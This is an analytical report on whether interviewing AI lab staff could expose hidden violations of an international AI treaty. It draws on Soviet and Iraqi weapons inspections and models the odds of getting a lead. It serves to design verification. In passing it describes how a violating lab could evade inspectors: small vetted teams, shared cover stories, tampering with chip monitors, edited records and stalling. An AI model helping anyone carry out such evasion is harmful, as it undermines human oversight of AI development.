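# Interviewing AI lab staff to detect concealed treaty violations

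## What interviews would have to reveal under an AI agreement

Interviews with AI lab staff could reveal a hidden treaty violation, but probably not reliably, and a round of interviews that found nothing would be weak evidence that a lab was complying. Interviews would most likely produce leads, such as two colleagues giving conflicting accounts of the same month, which someone would then have to check against records and machines. How often they produced leads would depend on how many people at the lab knew of the violation, whether the interviewers reached those people, and how well those people lied.

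The idea comes from arms control, where states that distrust each other check compliance. Researchers who want international limits on AI expect the same distrust, especially between the United States and China, so they have listed ways to check. An inspector here is someone who interviews staff on behalf of another state or an international body. A concealed violation is forbidden work that a lab or state hides from the other parties to an agreement.

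### Proposed agreements, and what exists now

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty would limit training, the stage at which a model learns from data, because larger training runs have tended to give more capable models. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps that chips carry out), and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The ceiling is low compared with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as much computation by the estimate the paper uses.

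A cap on computing would not be enough by itself. The MIRI team cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year, so it would also ban some research. The ban would cover research on ways to make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training over many small sites, and better AI chips. Applied work in fields such as medicine or robotics would stay legal.

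In the working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues, most of them researchers at the RAND think tank, ask how states could check compliance with whatever AI rules they agree on. They cover only very large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for months. One rule they consider would require developers to test how much a new model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to address any unmanageable risk before releasing it widely.

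No agreement of either kind is in force as of early December 2026. In September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration's name for AI), according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House and the Chinese State Council both described it as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with a separate channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to swap best practices for testing models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also mentions Trump's reluctance to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead. Nothing in these descriptions limits what a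 lab may train or lets a foreigner question its engineers. The MIRI team concedes that the political will for its treaty does not exist and suggests starting with confidence-building and transparency measures, and the dialogue is at most a first step of that sort.

### Three violations that staff might know about

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the computing a lab declares is what the lab claims it is, and that no large-scale computing goes undeclared, whether in data centres they know about or in ones they do not. If the agreement also bans research, a lab might hide misdeclared computing, undeclared computing or banned research, and its staff might know about any of these.

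The lab might run an undeclared training project on chips that inspectors already monitor. It would then have to explain what the chips were doing, for example by passing the run off as something permitted. Baker and colleagues would look for jobs that seem unnecessarily slow, or chips that use more power than the declared work needs. Staff could also know about the discrepancy. A few people would have written and launched the run and prepared its data; others might know only that a large block of chips was busy for a whole month. MIRI researchers calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model widely used for AI, would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies that about 130 would need three months. Breaking a limit set that low would take little hardware by industry standards, and perhaps few people.

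Many of the people who know of a hidden data centre may never have worked at the lab. Builders, electricians, chip suppliers and maintenance crews would know that the building exists, but possibly not what it is for. A researcher who uses it remotely might know only the name of an unfamiliar cluster. The MIRI team thinks that intelligence services could probably find sites down to roughly 10,000 H100-class chips, is unsure about sites with 1,000, and expects the search to become quite difficult below 100. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026), lead author on the earlier MIRI draft, calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge of all. Baker and colleagues point out that concealment measures such as building underground would probably take more accomplices. Interviews confined to a lab's researchers would miss most of these accomplices.

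Forbidden research leaves less evidence than other violations. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett, who found that about half of the innovations used in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, which is too little for satellites to detect. Testing whether an idea still works at scale takes larger experiments, which are easier to detect, but until then most of the evidence is in notes, code and people's memories. Interviews ought to add the most here, but the questions are also hardest to frame. Under the MIRI draft, a technical body would decide which research is prohibited and which is merely controlled, and could change the boundary later, so a researcher might honestly but wrongly deny doing forbidden work. Inspectors also need to learn what somebody did and in which month, because work that broke no rule before the agreement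 would be a violation afterwards. Scher's proposed interviews aim to find out whether researchers carried on once the restrictions took effect.

### How the proposals rate interviews

Published assessments have become more cautious. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that whistleblower programmes and interviews "are likely to be effective" for a wide range of claims. They estimated that interviews could be set up in under a year, and wanted them held in neutral places with guarantees of privacy and safety.

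A year later Baker and colleagues made interviews one of six layers of verification. Three of the layers are technical: security features built into AI chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure power draw and similar signals. The other three, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence agencies, rely on people. Baker and colleagues like interviews because they are simple and have precedents. States could start them at short notice, without waiting for new hardware, and use them to look for every kind of violation, including tampering with the technical layers. But they rate the effectiveness of interviews as "unclear", because it depends on how well accomplices can lie without being detected. They also write that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone. That claim is hard to reconcile with their rating of interviews, and the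 rating seems more reliable.

Baker and colleagues worry that a violator could confine the secret to a small group, vet its members and keep them under surveillance. Automation could shrink the group further as AI systems take over engineering work, though they expect some humans to remain, if only as managers and builders of data centres. They also worry that interviews could reveal too much. They suggest that both sides agree beforehand on a narrow scope of questions, because a state will not give foreign inspectors free access to its labs' trade secrets. That points towards a structured interview, with planned questions, a set order and a set way of recording and scoring the answers.

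Scher's 2026 paper is a catalogue of 28 mechanisms, eight of them aimed at covert projects. He sorts each group by an informal judgement of costs and benefits. Among the eight, interviews come fourth, behind whistleblowers and two forms of intelligence gathering, and ahead of international search warrants. He calls interviews straightforward to implement and notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to question staff at a facility. But he expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding a covert project. Ease and usefulness are separate matters here, and interviews do better on the first. (On lie-detection technology the proposals part ways: Scher would sponsor research into it, while Baker and colleagues decline to recommend that because of the potential for abuse.)

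Article IX of the MIRI draft would authorize American and Chinese interviewers to question researchers who used to work on restricted topics or who now work in neighbouring fields. The researcher's home state could oversee the interview to guard against misconduct. A different version of the clause, published online as *Article IX*, assigns the interviews to the agreement's own international agency and omits the line about home-state oversight. The difference matters because an official of the inspected state who sits in on an interview, known in weapons inspections as a minder, may protect the researcher from bullying but will also hear everything the researcher says.

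None of these ratings comes from a trial in which one team hid a project and another tried to find it through interviews. Baker and colleagues, like Scher and Thiergart, relied on the literature and conversations with experts, and Scher describes his own ranking as informal. The ratings are reasonable opinions about a method that nobody has had the chance to use at AI labs.

### Slips and whistleblowing

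A knowing employee is one who knows of the concealed violation. Such an employee becomes a whistleblower by choosing to tell the other side. Interviews, as Baker and colleagues define them, work on knowing employees who have chosen not to tell but give something away anyway. Suppose an engineer says that her team spent March upgrading a declared chatbot, but she cannot name anyone who tested the upgrade, and a colleague remembers the whole team being on loan to another project. The inspector has no confession, but does have an inconsistency and a reason to ask for the March records.

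Whistleblowing depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are, and it needs a safe channel and some reason to use it. Scher's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He would add asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The MIRI draft includes anonymous channels, protection for relatives and close associates, and a clause that voids any non-disclosure agreement that would prevent disclosure. The draft is hesitant about cash rewards, which a government might see as paying its citizens to defect. Catching a slip requires only an inspector who asks a question the interviewee has not prepared for and notices that the answer is odd.

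One meeting can serve both purposes. Baker and colleagues want employees to meet inspectors regularly face to face, partly so that employers and states find it harder to suppress whistleblowers. If everyone has these meetings, attending one doesn't single anyone out. An interview programme might therefore owe some of its successes to people who were waiting for a chance to talk, and those successes would not be evidence that inspectors are good at catching liars. The hopeful 2024 verdict covered whistleblowers and interviews in a single sentence, so it is a poor guide to how much inspectors would learn from slips alone.

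### Error rates and an invented lab

How strong a slip is as evidence depends on how often inspectors misread people. Suppose a lab has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 20 know of a hidden, forbidden training project. Both numbers are assumptions, chosen partly to make the arithmetic easy. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the models' papers and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. A secret team of 20 would be very small by comparison, but it is more plausible if AI systems do much of the work or the violation is modest.

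Four terms describe how well interviews would do at such a lab.

The hit rate is the share of lies that an inspector judges to be lies. If all 20 employees who know about the project deny that it exists and the inspector judges 10 of them to be lying, the hit rate is 50%.

The false alarm rate is the share of true statements that the inspector judges to be lies. If 100 people truthfully say they know of no violation, and the inspector disbelieves 30 of them, the false alarm rate is 30%.

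The base rate is the share of people being checked who lie, or the share of labs being checked that violate the agreement. In the hypothetical lab, if every employee who knows about the violation lies and nobody else does, the base rate of lying is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. If one lab in ten hides a violation, the base rate for labs is 10%.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a finding is if there is a violation than if there is none. Suppose inspectors would hear conflicting accounts of what a cluster was doing at 60% of labs that hide a training run, and at 20% of honest labs, where people forget. The ratio is then 3, and multiplying the initial odds of a violation by it gives the odds after the finding. If one lab in ten is cheating, conflicting accounts raise the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. That may well justify a request for records, but it is far from proof,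 since the lab is still three times as likely to be honest as to be cheating.

Whether an employee is lying and whether a lab is violating the agreement are separate questions that are easy to confuse. In the invented lab, 980 of the 1,000 staff would be telling the truth when they said they knew of no forbidden project, so an inspector who spoke to only a few people could easily interview none of the other 20. An inspector who disbelieves 30% of truthful people will also come away from every lab, including those with nothing to hide, with a list of apparent liars.

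## What weapons inspectors learned by interviewing scientists

Weapons inspectors have questioned the staff of programmes that governments were hiding, and in several cases other evidence later showed who had told the truth. Their experience is the closest available test of interviews under a treaty. Inspectors in the Soviet Union and Iraq found useful contradictions in what staff told them, mostly when they already had a defector's account or purchase records to ask about. Inspectors also visited an Iraqi germ weapons plant repeatedly over three years without establishing what it had made. By 2003 they doubted Iraqi denials that turned out to be largely true.

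This history leaves out programmes that stayed hidden, so it probably makes inspectors look more successful than they were. Most of the accounts also come from participants with reputations to defend, although UNMOVIC, the UN commission that inspected Iraq in 2002 and 2003, intended its review of lessons learned to be frank about its own side's mistakes.

### The right to interview under the Chemical Weapons Convention

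Scher cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, as the precedent for interviews at AI labs. The Convention's Verification Annex allows inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to interview any personnel of the facility they are inspecting to establish relevant facts, with representatives of the inspected state present. The inspectors may request only information they need for the inspection. The state may object that a question is irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists on the question, the team must submit it in writing for the state to answer. The team may note in its report that the state refused an interview or blocked a question.

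Under the Convention, the inspected state has the right to have a minder present at interviews. This suits states that worry about their companies' trade secrets, and the minder can clear up honest mistakes on the spot. But an employee who knows about a violation and wants to talk has no chance to do so in private, and disputed questions go to officials with time to draft a reply, when the chemist's first reaction might have been more informative. The inspectors' right to interview also covers only the facility's own personnel, so they can't use it to question a chemist who resigned last year. The MIRI draft treaty would cover former researchers. States would probably accept a clause like the Convention's for AI labs more readily than one that allowed private interviews, but inspectors would catch fewer slips under it.

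### The Soviet laboratory Vector, 1991

In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet research director, defected to Britain and described a large secret programme of biological weapons, which a 1972 treaty had banned. Under American and British pressure, Mikhail Gorbachev invited a joint team to visit four institutes in January 1991, as the British microbiologist David Kelly recounts in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). All four belonged to Biopreparat, which the Soviet government presented as civilian. Diplomats spent so long negotiating access, recording and visit length that the institutes had time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

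Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief, escorted the visitors. He defected to the United States in 1992, and *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman 1999) describes the tour from the host's side. The bus driver had orders not to hurry, and institute directors gave long lectures and stocked up on vodka and cognac. At Obolensk, an institute south of Moscow, the director warned that anyone who entered certain laboratories might have to spend a couple of weeks in quarantine, although Alibek had just had them disinfected. The visitors had two days at each institute. At a site with thousands of staff, they met perhaps ten to thirty people, according to Frontline's interview with Frank Malinoski, a medical virologist on the American side.

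One cover story failed at Obolensk. Christopher Davis, a British member of the team, wanted to look inside a dark test chamber, and a Soviet scientist grabbed his torch. When Davis eventually shone it on the steel door, he saw that it was badly dented. Davis recalls in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that the hosts said workmen had hammered the door to make it fit. Alibek says the scientist had forgotten his script, which was to admit that there had been explosions and say they were for research on protecting soldiers. The scripted lie was better because it fitted the dents, but Alibek thought the visitors would have drawn the right conclusion anyway.

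At Vector, a virus research complex at Koltsovo in Siberia, the sensitive subject was smallpox. After the disease was eradicated, only two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow, were supposed to keep the virus. Accounts differ on what Vector's staff revealed. Kelly writes that technical staff admitted doing research on smallpox and that senior officials then contradicted them. Malinoski remembers being told that Vector was working with smallpox, which came as a complete surprise, and he reported it to American intelligence, according to the writer Wendy Orent (1999). Davis remembers that his hosts talked about cloning DNA from a variant of smallpox, denied having the virus when he asked, and then kept his group waiting in a room for about an hour while they telephoned around the site. Alibek doesn't mention the incident, and writes that the visitors had seen enough to be suspicious but that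 the Soviet side had "given nothing away".

Cloned fragments of DNA cannot infect anybody, and Alibek told Orent that the Soviets had devised the DNA explanation in 1988 or 1989 as a cover story for visiting American inspectors. The remark that alarmed the visitors may therefore have been a rehearsed line, and the slip may have been the panic after the next question. This would reconcile most of the accounts, but Kelly's version, in which junior staff blurted out the truth, is also possible. The difference matters for an interview programme because Kelly's version depends on staff talking carelessly, while the other depends on interviewers asking a follow-up question that the script did not cover.

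The suspicion was probably right. After defecting, Alibek said that in December 1990, a month before the visit, Vector had developed an industrial process for producing smallpox. Orent reports that some American officials doubted parts of his testimony, but that senior intelligence officers and government scientists believed the part about smallpox because it was technically detailed and other evidence supported it. Vector's director, Lev Sandakchiev, later insisted that Russian scientists had not worked with live virus until 1997.

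Orent also reports that on a bus at Vector in December 1994, a Russian virologist casually told an American adviser that researchers in one of the buildings had the smallpox virus. Russia had moved its official stock to Vector that same year, with the World Health Organization's permission, so the comment may not have been a slip. An inspector who did not know about the move would have made too much of the remark.

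Malinoski heard some of the most revealing talk in corridors. Away from the tape recorders, the director of Obolensk hinted that the Americans did not know how virulent plague could be. An interview limited to planned questions across a table would miss such boasts. But little came of the leads from the visit. Malinoski thinks the two governments should have demanded a full list of the scientists and an end to the work. The Soviet side asked to inspect American sites instead, and the effort stalled.

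### Iraq's hidden programmes, 1991–98

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. A Special Commission (UNSCOM, later replaced by UNMOVIC) and, for nuclear work, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked whether Iraq complied. Their inspectors were authorised to go anywhere at any time, and they interviewed many Iraqi scientists.

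In 1991 Iraq declared that it had done only laboratory research on VX, a nerve agent. By 1995 UNSCOM had evidence of a much larger programme, and in 1996 Iraq declared that it had produced 3.9 tonnes of VX and 60 tonnes of key ingredients. It also admitted that it had concealed parts of the programme and had destroyed the VX and the relevant documents in 1991. UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* reviews how inspectors uncovered the programme. They found records of large purchases of ingredients, which former suppliers helped to confirm. They also searched for documents and found some papers on VX, and defectors described work on loading it into weapons. Interviews with Iraqi scientists and technicians helped to identify gaps in Iraq's declarations.

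Finding a gap is a modest contribution, and it is impossible to say how much the interviews helped bring about the 1996 declaration, because the inspectors used all these methods together. UNMOVIC's view is that only a combination of tools could have worked. The declaration also left questions about VX unresolved. In 1998 a national laboratory found breakdown products of VX on fragments of missile warheads. Iraq disputed the finding, and three laboratories tested other fragments without settling the dispute. UNMOVIC still listed VX as an unresolved issue in March 2003.

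Interviews were less effective at exposing the biological programme. Iraq first admitted to research at a single site and said that another, Al Hakam, would make vaccines or microbial protein. Inspectors visited Al Hakam every year from 1991 to 1994. They noticed its air defences, its bunker-like buildings and the weak economic case for making protein there, but found no proof that it had made weapons. Their expertise also misled them. Al Hakam's biological containment was so poor that they thought nobody could have produced dangerous germs there, but Iraq had accepted risks that Western laboratories would not. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that Al Hakam had produced biological weapons agents, after inspectors learned of large, unexplained imports of growth medium for bacteria.

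The following month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that two civilian sites had also made germs for weapons. One was a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant, which inspectors had visited between 1991 and 1995 and judged legitimate. The plant had needed only minor adjustments for weapons work and had not been used for it for long. UNMOVIC lists staff interviews among the methods that a determined deception campaign could influence.

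The IAEA's experience in Iraq suggests that the value of interviews depended heavily on whom Iraq sent. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a recorded conversation that identifies speakers only by first name, an inspector called Jacques says that Iraq at first sent people who had been briefed but did not really know the subject. Their mistakes created new inconsistencies, and both sides wasted time on them. His colleague Rich remembers that some of the world's best experts on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, could not make sense of an Iraqi design. Iraq took two years to produce the man who could explain it, and he did so in five minutes. Rich thinks that early access to the right people would have cut about four years of work on the centrifuges to about four months. Jacques also says that real progress on centrifuges came only after August 1995, when the IAEA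 could question anyone who had worked on a given report.

A spokesman who knows nothing he could let slip is an obstacle even if everything he says is true. Rich also remembers a decent man who sweated whenever he began to repeat the official account. Inspectors naturally remember a man who sweated and have no such story about liars who stayed calm, so anecdotes like this don't show how often liars give themselves away.

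The inspectors' technique was often poor. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a chapter from 2007, describes inspectors who asked vague questions hoping for a lead, which did not work. Some of the audio recordings were unintelligible, and when interviewers compared notes afterwards, they found that they had understood the same answers very differently. UNMOVIC recommends that interviewers know the subject in detail and agree beforehand who will ask what and when, which amounts to a structured interview. Nobody compared the two styles in Iraq, so it is unknown how much better the results would have been.

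### Private interviews in Iraq, 2002–03

UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002 with much stronger rights under Security Council Resolution 1441. UNMOVIC and the IAEA could now interview anyone they chose, wherever they chose, privately and without Iraqi observers. They could also take interviewees and their families abroad.

Few scientists wanted to be interviewed in private without a tape recorder. By 18 February 2003 UNMOVIC had interviewed only three that way, and the people it approached after them insisted on a recording, according to Reuters. Time's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* reported that one academic insisted on having an Iraqi official in the room. On 7 March Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's head, told the Security Council that UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for private interviews and 10 had accepted its terms, seven of them in the previous week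 (CNN, *Transcript of Blix's U.N. presentation*, 2003). The IAEA, which let interviewees make tapes, had held five interviews by mid-February and went on to hold 17.

Inspectors could learn very little from a scientist's refusal to be interviewed without a tape or a minder. A scientist with a secret would want one to prove his loyalty, and a scientist with no secret would want one to show his own government that he had said nothing wrong. If both refuse at about the same rate, the likelihood ratio of a refusal is close to 1, and it should barely change an inspector's opinion. The sudden rise in acceptances is also hard to interpret. Blix said that the Iraqi side seemed to have encouraged people not to ask for minders or tapes, so some of the seven who accepted may have been obeying an instruction.

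Blix doubted that inspectors could rule out undue influence anywhere inside Iraq, and he planned to request interviews abroad shortly, but inspections ended eleven days later. Jacques, the IAEA inspector, had always been skeptical of interviews abroad. He says that scientists would have left their families behind, so anyone ordered to hide something would have kept hiding it. Resolution 1441 did allow families to travel, though few people could bring every relative who might suffer. UNMOVIC also would not take anyone who declined to go, and according to Time, Blix said that it was "not going to abduct anybody".

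Blix called the interviews useful despite their shortcomings, but in his speech he didn't credit them with any particular discovery. The scientists had little left to reveal on the largest question, whether Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons, so the lack of a credited discovery isn't evidence that they lied well.

### True denials that inspectors doubted

The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. UNMOVIC concluded in 2007 that much of the material in Iraq's declarations after 1995 seemed accurate, with a few exceptions. Iraq did work on forbidden missiles between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were there. Outside experts calculated that one of them, the Al Samoud 2, could exceed the permitted range.

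Inspectors had good reason to doubt Iraq's accounts, because Iraq had lied to them repeatedly until 1995 and had destroyed weapons and records with nobody watching. UNMOVIC describes Iraq's later declarations as relying partly on memory, best guesses and back-calculation, which did not satisfy inspectors who wanted precise figures. The inspectors were looking for vagueness and errors as signs of concealment, but honest people recalling quantities from years earlier will also be vague and sometimes wrong.

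A denial is weak evidence for much the same reason as a refusal. A country would deny having hidden weapons whether or not it had them, so even repeated denials will not reassure a suspicious inspector. From the mid-1990s onwards, the UN increasingly expected Iraq to prove that it had nothing left. UNMOVIC thinks any inspected country would find this very difficult, and in many cases impossible. "Proving the negative is a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections," it concludes. It contrasts Iraq with South Africa and Libya, which admitted their past programmes and invited inspectors to verify them, and whose declarations inspectors accepted. Inspectors there could check what the country had admitted, which is much easier than checking that something does not exist.

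Iraq's true account of destroying its bulk biological agent also contained at least one false detail. In 2004, Iraqi scientists admitted to the Survey Group that the destruction had taken place at a site Iraq had never declared. An inspector who had caught that lie in 2002 might reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that the agent still existed. People can lie in interviews for reasons unrelated to the violation under investigation.

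Jacques describes two smaller cases. For a long time IAEA inspectors did not believe that two Iraqi teams whose work overlapped had never been in contact, and they kept asking and rejecting the answer. Eventually they put both teams at one table, and the two groups so plainly hated each other that Jacques decided they had been telling the truth. On another occasion Iraqi officials repeatedly apologised that a man he had asked for did not want to see him, which looked like an excuse. When they finally met, the man angrily berated him for the whole meeting, and Jacques concluded that the reluctance had been genuine. In both cases another meeting corrected the mistake, which is a reason to interview people more than once before deciding that they are lying.

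### Syria since 2013

Syria may eventually provide a better test than Iraq of how well interviewers detect false statements. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. OPCW staff then spent a decade questioning Syrian officials about gaps in the declaration. By late 2024 they had raised 26 issues and settled seven. Bashar al-Assad's government fell that December, and the new authorities promised to cooperate, so inspectors can now repeat their questions to people who no longer answer to Assad's officials. By comparing the two sets of answers, the OPCW could count how many earlier statements were false and how many of those its interviewers had suspected at the time. That would come close to a hit rate from the field, which is not available from Vector or Iraq. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

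### How far these cases carry over to software

Iraq was a defeated country under sanctions. UNMOVIC itself thinks the power to go anywhere at any time is unlikely to be a model for future inspections, and the United States and China would probably not grant it to each other. The 1991 visits and the 1992 Trilateral Agreement are a closer match for an AI treaty, because nuclear powers inspected each other and the technology had civilian uses. Under the agreement, Russia, Britain and the United States could visit one another's non-military biological sites. Host facilities had to provide staff who were authorized to discuss past activity, though these might be either the right experts or more spokesmen who had been briefed on what to say.

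The arrangement did not last, because Russia refused to open its military sites and companies objected. Kelly writes that the drug company Pfizer, worried about its commercial secrets, let Russian visitors in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally. AI companies would probably react the same way, since their training methods are valuable and an engineer can give one away in a sentence. Baker and colleagues propose a narrow scope of questions to meet that objection, but it would also have ruled out some of the most useful disclosures in these cases, such as the corridor boasts at Obolensk.

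The largest difference between inspecting weapons programs and inspecting AI labs is the physical evidence. Iraq had to import tonnes of growth medium to make germs, and inspectors learned more from those imports in 1995 than from four years of talking to staff. The rough equivalent for a large forbidden training run is the chips and electricity it uses. Small forbidden experiments, for which inspectors would rely on interviews most, have no equivalent, and in Iraq interviews achieved the least when there was no outside evidence.

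Like the vaccine plant, a training cluster can do both permitted and forbidden work. The same chips can run a permitted job in February and a forbidden one in March, with no building work and no chemical residue. Staff could describe the cluster's normal use honestly and would need to lie about only a few weeks. Inspectors from leading labs could also repeat the mistake made at Al Hakam if they assumed that a forbidden project must look like one of their own.

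Software work routinely leaves dated records, such as code changes, messages and job schedules. These could show what an honest team was doing in a given month, whereas the Iraqi chemists had only their memories. A compliant lab could therefore clear itself more easily, provided the agreement required labs to keep such records from the start. A violator could still edit the records, and UN inspectors in Iraq received forged documents along with real ones.

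The Soviet hosts chose which scientists the inspectors met, and for years Iraq did too. If the invented lab could do the same, it would leave out the employees who knew about the project, and everyone the inspectors met could sincerely deny that it existed. The lab could also stall, as Iraq did for two years with its centrifuge expert. That was a long delay even in the 1990s, and at the rate the MIRI team cites, a forbidden project's computing needs would fall about ninefold in the same time.

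## Choosing whom to interview at an AI lab and protecting them

An agreement would have to let inspectors, not the lab, choose whom to interview. At the hypothetical lab, inspectors who chose 50 of the 1,000 technical staff at random would probably meet at least one of the 20 who know about the hidden run, but would probably still leave without a lead. They would do better by interviewing more people or by focusing on the jobs most likely to involve a hidden run. The lab could offset much of that gain by telling fewer people about the run, which gets easier as AI agents take over research.

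### How many people it takes to build a model

The contributor lists for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini, models from 2023 and 2024, ran from 287 to 1,254 names. Baker and colleagues counted 85, 222 and 712 "core contributors" among them. More recent lists vary even more in length. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) credits over 3,000 people, including operations staff. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, names 318 people, 270 in research and engineering and 48 in business and compliance. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026), on a South Korean model, names only 43: 18 model engineers, 20 data engineers, two people who ran the computing infrastructure and three in business and compliance.

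None of these lists shows how many people would know about a hidden run. Labs decide whom to credit, and Baker and colleagues point out that the lists probably omit people who could notice a violation, such as data centre maintenance crews and suppliers' staff. But a secret model needs no product launch or published paper, so a violator could do without many of the people listed. The South Korean list is probably the best guide to a small project, because 40 people did the technical work on a model that nobody was hiding. By that standard, 20 employees who know about the run is a low but believable number for a team that wants to stay small.

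The lists also show that some team members soon move on. Ten of DeepSeek's 270 researchers and engineers had left by the time the paper came out, and five of the 43 South Koreans had changed employer or affiliation. To reach a whole project team, inspectors would need the names of current staff and of people who had recently left. Former staff may also be freer to talk, since the lab no longer pays them, although their government can still punish them.

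### Jobs that touch a hidden run

Baker and colleagues list the employees who would have information about each type of violation. For an undeclared run on chips that inspectors already know about, they name the people who do the work, the officials who order it, the staff who manage the cluster, anyone who tampers with monitoring equipment and, less obviously, the engineers on a permitted project that the lab has altered to hide the forbidden one. For a hidden data centre, they add finance, procurement and legal staff, security guards and suppliers. The table below combines their list with some inferences about what each person would see.

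| Job | What the person would probably notice | Would they know it was forbidden? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers on the run | The run itself | Almost certainly |
| Managers and officials who approved it | The decision and the cover story | Almost certainly |
| Engineers on a permitted project used as cover | Their project used fewer chips than the lab declared | Perhaps |
| Cluster operations | Which chips were busy, when, and under whose account | Perhaps |
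| Data engineers | A large dataset with no matching product | Perhaps |
| Finance and procurement | Chip rentals or power bills charged to an odd budget | Probably not |
| Security | A new access list, or a room that few people may enter | Probably not |

The people in the lower rows are useful because they have less to hide. A finance officer who thinks an invoice was routine will probably describe it accurately if an inspector asks. Data engineers made up nearly half of the South Korean team, so they deserve more attention than they might get from inspectors who expect AI labs to be staffed mostly by researchers. A violator could avoid involving data engineers, though, by reusing data it had already prepared for a permitted model.

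Some violations need rare specialists. A lab that had to defeat monitoring devices built into or attached to its chips would probably want experts in hardware security. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 such researchers, counting graduate students, and another estimated at least 200 serious ones in Europe. Inspectors could interview nearly all of them. But these are two people's guesses, and intelligence agencies presumably employ specialists whom academics have never met. Elsewhere in the supply chain, the chipmaker TSMC and the cloud provider AWS each have around 100,000 employees, so interviewers could reach only a tiny fraction of them.

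### The chance of getting a lead

The chance that a random sample of staff produces a lead depends on the number of staff (N), the number of interviews (n), the number of employees who know of the violation (K), and the probability that such an employee gives something away when interviewed (s).

The inspectors pick any particular knowing employee with probability n/N. That employee therefore produces a lead with probability s × n/N, and fails to produce one with probability 1 − s × n/N. All K of them fail with probability (1 − s × n/N)^K. The chance of at least one lead is what remains:

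**chance of a lead = 1 − (1 − s × n/N)^K**

Setting s to 1 gives the chance of simply meeting a knowing employee, whether or not anything slips out. With 50 interviews among 1,000 staff, each knowing employee has a 5% chance of selection. The chance that the inspectors miss all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so they meet at least one about 64% of the time. (The formula treats the selections as independent. An exact calculation, in which nobody is picked twice, gives 64.5%.)

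If a knowing employee gives something away in one interview out of five (s = 0.2), each of the 20 has only a 1% chance of being picked and giving something away. The chance of a lead is then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

| Interviews | Knowing employees | Chance of meeting at least one | Chance of a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 200 | 20 | 99% | 56% |
| 50 | 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 200 | 5 | 67% | 18% |
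| All 1,000 | 20 | 100% | 99% |
| All 1,000 | 5 | 100% | 67% |
| All 1,000 | 2 | 100% | 36% |

The figure of 0.2 is an assumption, and nobody has measured the true figure at an AI lab. If it were 0.1, the chance of a lead from 50 interviews would fall from 18% to about 10%. The formula multiplies s by n, so doubling the chance of a slip helps as much as doubling the number of interviews. Better questions could therefore save inspectors a lot of travel by reducing the number of interviews they need.

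Slips are also unlikely to be independent. If employees who know about the violation share a good cover story, they will tend to all avoid slipping, so the real chance of getting a lead from a large group is probably lower than the formula gives. This matters most in the rows where inspectors interview everyone.

Inspectors can catch two employees who know of a violation contradicting each other only if they interview both. With 50 interviews, they would have about a 26% chance of meeting at least two of the 20 who know, compared with about 93% with 200 interviews. If inspectors can interview only a few people, they might do better to pick a few teams and interview everyone in them, so that accounts of the same work overlap, though they might pick the wrong teams.

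Inspectors could also return for more interviews. Four rounds of 50, each with a newly drawn sample of staff, give about a 55% chance of a lead, roughly the same as 200 interviews in one visit. This assumes that someone who kept the secret in one round is just as likely to let it slip in a later one, although staff would have compared notes on the questions between rounds.

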